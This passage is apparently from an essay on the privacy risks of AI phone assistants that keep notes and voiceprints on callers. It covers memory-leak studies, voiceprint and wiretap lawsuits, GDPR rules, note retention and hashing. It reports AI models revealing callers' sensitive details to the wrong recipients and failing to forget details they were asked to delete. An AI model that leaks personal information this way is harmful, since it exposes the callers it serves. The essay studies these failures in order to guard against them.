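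In one test, a relative asked whether a patient was the one with dermatology or "the STI chart" (for a sexually transmitted infection). One system confirmed the STI chart and another said dermatology, even though both had marked their answers as redacted. These systems knew who was asking, whereas a phone assistant does not.

### Notes in the wrong setting

Anna expects her physiotherapist to know about her knee, but she may not want her landlord to know. In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004), privacy means that information moves only in ways that fit the norms of the setting.

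In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respect those norms. They invented ten people with about 147 personal details each and had models write messages on their behalf to recipients such as landlords and loan officers. In one message about a lease, a model told the landlord that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended.

The researchers counted a detail as leaked if the model revealed it where it didn't belong even once across all the tasks, each attempted five times. GPT-4o leaked 14.8% of the details, GPT-5 leaked 25.1% and Qwen-3 32B leaked 69.1%. The risk in any single message is much lower, because these totals build up over many messages. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and the repeated attempts brought the total to 25.1%. Telling GPT-5 to protect privacy reduced its leaks but also made it leave out details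 the recipient needed.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the published data because many labels are missing, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of the gaps may be deliberate, because Mireshghallah and colleagues kept a label only when all three simulated attitudes to privacy produced the same one. This rule left about 56 of the 147 details in each task unlabelled.

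The models are also old, and newer ones may do better. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a second study, in which training models to reason about what is appropriate in a given setting substantially reduced improper disclosure.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, still found the problem. It gave 18 models notes about a user and questions that called for only some of them. The median model let irrelevant notes from another part of the user's life affect its answers in 53% of cases. But the researchers had searched for cases that made models fail, so the rate in ordinary conversation is probably much lower.

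Harmless notes can also reveal something sensitive when combined. Suppose Anna mentions an appointment date on one call and a booking code on another, and a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 such cases, in which no single session reveals the secret, and gave the assistant an ordinary task that didn't require the secret. With six memory systems, the assistant stated the complete secret in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, compared with 22.9% when it had the full history.

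LangMem, the system with the lowest rate, seems to have done well largely because it lost information. It supplied the service, place and date together in only 60% of trials. When all three reached the model, the assistant stated the full secret in 11% to 14% of answers, whichever of the six systems had supplied them. This test used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, so the rates may not carry over to stronger ones. Still, the clinic can keep fewer notes and load fewer at once. Screening each note as the software writes it won't solve the problem, because each one looks innocent alone.

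### Asking before making a voiceprint

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is one of the strictest American laws on voiceprints, and it lets individuals sue. Before making a voiceprint, an operator must tell the caller in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying voiceprints, and it generally needs consent to share them. A recorded announcement at the start of a call meets none of these requirements by itself.

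Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The BL:UF's *Walmart's Privacy Policy Has Let It Collect Your Face, Voice, and Fingerprints* reports that plaintiffs could previously claim for every scan, but a 2024 amendment limits each person to one award per method of collection. A shop that unlawfully made voiceprints of 5,000 callers would still face damages of $5 million to $25 million. The act excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, so it might not apply to the clinic, but a court would have to decide whether a phone call counts as such a setting.

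Customers sued Walmart under the act on 4 August 2026. They allege that its AI phone system makes voiceprints of all customer service callers without their consent. In *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers’ voice prints*, Robert (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that callers hear only that the call and their voice "may be recorded for business purposes, including fraud prevention". The plaintiffs also allege that Walmart never published the required retention schedule.

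In its privacy notice, Walmart promises to destroy biometric identifiers when their purpose ends, three years after the customer's last interaction, or when a law requires it, whichever comes first. Campoy (2026), in *Walmart News*, reports that Walmart also states in the notice that it makes voiceprints only when people use voice search or its shopping assistant, Sparky. If that is accurate, the case may depend on what the phone system does with a caller's voice.

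A similar suit against Lowe's followed in September. A discussion-site post, *Lowe's Hit with Class Action over Collection of Voiceprints* (LampLighter, 2026), quotes the complaint as alleging "upon information and belief" that Lowe's makes voiceprints from at least some calls. Lawyers use that phrase for something a plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand. Recording a call is common and doesn't in itself produce a voiceprint, so the plaintiff will need evidence of what happened after the recording. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on these claims in the Walmart or Lowe's case.

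In June a federal judge in California refused to throw out an Illinois woman's voiceprint claims against Meta, because the parties still disputed whether the company had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her (Law360, *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*). The case, which concerns Messenger users, is continuing (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle*, 2026). In September a judge dismissed a separate California suit against Meta because he found that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, 2026).

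The September ruling is little help to an operator that answers calls from the public. A company whose users have accounts can ask for authorisation at sign-up, but Anna has no account with the assistant and has accepted no terms.

Having user accounts doesn't protect a company from lawsuits, either. A federal judge has certified a class of Illinois residents for whom Amazon created an Alexa voiceprint since June 2014. *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025), updated on 7 October 2026, listed mediation for 29 October and reported no settlement.

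### What European law asks of notes and voices

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, any note about an identifiable caller is personal data. An operator needs a legal basis for keeping the note, must tell callers about it, and may keep only the details its purpose requires, for only as long as they are needed. Consent is one possible basis, but a plumber could probably rely instead on a legitimate interest in remembering which boiler a customer owns.

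Voiceprints get stronger protection because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies. For most businesses, the realistic exception is explicit consent. A recording falls under this rule only when software processes it to identify the speaker. Consent must be freely given, so a clinic that offers voice recognition must also offer patients who refuse it an alternative, such as a passcode.

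Article 9, the strictest part of the law, also covers health information, so it applies to a clinic's written notes about callers' health even if the clinic stores no voiceprints. The note about Anna's knee needs an exception, as a voiceprint would, and the clinic can probably use the exception for providing health care.

Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, written for the law firm ZwillGen, that an assistant's saved memory may look much like a conventional database. If so, people can have rights to see, correct and delete what it contains. California's privacy law also counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. If a model concludes from Anna's calls that she is anxious, she may have the same rights over that conclusion as over her own words.

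These rights give impostors another route to the notes. A woman who can't get Anna's notes from the assistant could write to the clinic, posing as Anna, and ask for a copy of everything it holds about her. The clinic should demand as much proof of identity for that request as it does for test results. If the notes are filed under a shared landline, staff also have to remove what Anna's son said before sending Anna her copy.

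### When the supplier is also listening

Wiretap laws can apply to a call even if nobody makes a voiceprint. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit in California state court against SoundHound, which supplies voice agents to restaurants. The plaintiff alleges that she called a Chipotle restaurant, that SoundHound's agent answered, transcribed the call as she spoke, and collected her name and card details, and that SoundHound kept the information to improve its models. She says she was told that the call "will be recorded" but not that another company would use it for its own purposes.

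The plaintiff relies on three sections of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which cover intercepting communications in transit, recording confidential conversations without everyone's consent, and recording certain mobile and cordless calls. Her interception claim depends partly on whether SoundHound was only the restaurant's tool or a third party with its own purposes. To show that it had its own purposes, she quotes SoundHound's privacy policy, in which the company describes using conversations to improve its services.

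The clinic can reduce this risk with a contract that forbids its supplier from training models on patients' calls. Its opening message should also tell callers that an AI is answering, that it keeps notes and which company runs it.

A suit against Granola, which makes an AI notetaker for meetings, concerns the same imbalance between the customer and everyone else. The plaintiff alleges that Granola makes notifying other participants optional, and that on some plans it uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. Participants without an account can't opt out, and neither can Anna if the clinic's supplier offers that choice only to the clinic.

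Google has so far had more success. In July 2026 a federal court dismissed a complaint about its Gemini AI in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed or explained how they were concretely harmed. They have since amended the complaint. Caller notes could make it easier for someone like Anna to identify such information, because a summary filed under her number records what the system took from her call, but she would still have to show harm.

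### The operators' reply

Operators can answer that callers consent, that they want to be remembered, and that memory helps to stop fraud.

Staying on the line is weak consent when Anna needs an appointment and has no other number to call. The assistant could ask for consent instead. If the question takes ten seconds and the clinic asks each of its 5,000 patients once, it takes about 14 hours of their time. In the clinic's hypothetical figures, letting known callers skip screening saves 25 minutes a day, so the time saved would match the time spent asking after about 33 working days if everyone agreed, or about 67 if half did. In Illinois, the clinic would need consent in writing before it made any voiceprint the act covers, perhaps through a form sent by text.

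Asking patients would also show whether they want the service. If the operator remembers everyone by default, the clinic can't tell a patient who likes it from one who doesn't know about it. If nine in ten patients say yes when asked, the claim that they want it is well founded, but if only three in ten do, the clinic has been remembering most of its patients for its own convenience.

Fraud prevention is a better argument for keeping some records than for making voiceprints. A count of failed passcode attempts protects Anna and reveals little about her. A watchlist of 20 fraudsters' voices affects every innocent caller, because the software has to make a voiceprint of each caller, however briefly, to check it against the list. Fraudsters are unlikely to sign the release that the Illinois act requires, and the act has no general exception for fraud prevention.

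The plaintiff in the Lowe's complaint argues that people can't replace their voices as they can a password, which is partly right. If voiceprints were stolen, the operator could use different software to make new ones that don't match them. But Anna would still have the same voice, and anyone with a recording of it could try to clone it. A clinic that keeps voiceprints should therefore delete the recordings it made them from as soon as it can.

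### Which safeguards help the caller

Beside leaves its memory feature off by default, which protects people who call businesses that never change the setting. But only the business can change it, not the caller, and Beside's controls apply only to a whole line. If Anna objected, a clinic that used Beside would have to either stop remembering everyone on that line or keep remembering her.

Keeping a separate memory for each phone line helps keep notes from turning up in the wrong setting. If a clinic has one number for physiotherapy and another for sexual health, the receptionist on one line won't bring up what Anna said on the other. Separate memories don't help if the clinic has only one number, or if two people in a household ring the same line.

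Deleting notes sooner reduces all three harms, and operators may lose less by it than they expect. Suppose Anna's calls come at random, 60 days apart on average, and the software deletes each note after *T* days. The chance that the note from her last call still exists when she rings again is 1 − *e*^(−*T*/60).

| Notes kept for | Chance that the last call's note is still there |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% |
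| 90 days | 78% |
| 180 days | 95% |
| One year | 99.8% |

Keeping notes for a year instead of 180 days doubles the amount stored about the caller but helps on only about one call in 20. The deadline for deleting a note should run from the call that produced it. Under a rule like Walmart's, the three-year period restarts with every interaction, so a company could keep a regular customer's voiceprint for decades unless the purpose for collecting it ended first.

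Deletion has to remove the data, because models don't reliably withhold details they have been told to forget. In *GateMem*, people asked the assistant to forget a detail, and someone later tried to recover it, sometimes with a yes-or-no question. In the medical cases, assistants built on GPT-5.4 failed 2.3% to 9.0% of these tests, and those built on Llama 4 Maverick failed 12.4% to 54.8%. The clinic's code should erase the note, the transcript it came from and any summary that includes it.

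### Why hashing a phone number protects little

An operator may say it stores phone numbers only in hashed form. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length code that can't be directly reversed. The software hashes each incoming number and looks for the same code on file, so it never has to store the number.

A thief who copies the file can hash every possible phone number and see which codes match. A US number has ten digits, and neither the area code nor the three digits after it can start with 0 or 1. That leaves at most

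8 × 10² × 8 × 10² × 10⁴ = 6.4 billion numbers.

A modern graphics card can compute billions of simple hashes a second, so it would recover all the clinic's numbers in seconds.

A deliberately slow hash makes this harder. If each attempt takes a tenth of a second, one processor would need about 20 years to try every number. But most of a local clinic's patients may share an area code, which has at most 8 million numbers, and one processor could try those in about nine days. Someone who already knows Anna's number needs only one attempt to find out whether she is a patient.

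Mixing a secret key into the hash works better, as long as the thief doesn't also get the key. Even then, hashing hides only the number, and a note that reads "Anna Berg, sore knee, son will ring next time" still identifies her. Hashing also doesn't stop an impostor whose call displays Anna's number, because the software hashes that number and finds her notes as usual. Ordinary hashing doesn't work for voiceprints, since two recordings of Anna produce slightly different vectors, and slightly different inputs produce completely different codes.

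### Correcting a mistake

Beside's operators can correct the name stored for a caller, and the receptionist uses the new version on the next call. They can read the written summary but can't change it or add to it. If the summary wrongly recorded that Anna's son handles her calls, the clinic's staff would see the mistake but couldn't fix it themselves. Turning memory off for the line would stop the receptionist from reading the summary but wouldn't correct it. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, so a European clinic would need Beside's help to comply.

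When a caller has been stored under the owner's or a colleague's name, Beside's November 2026 fix corrects or clears the name after later calls with the same person. If a caller rings once a year, the wrong name could therefore stay on file for a year unless somebody notices it. As a side effect, the receptionist no longer uses a caller's name if it matches the first name of the owner or a colleague. If one of the clinic's nurses were called Anna, Anna Berg would get the standard greeting.

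Separate, dated notes are easier to correct than one running summary. Staff could remove the line about Anna's son and leave the rest alone. They should ask for her passcode first, because an impostor could also call and ask them to change her record.
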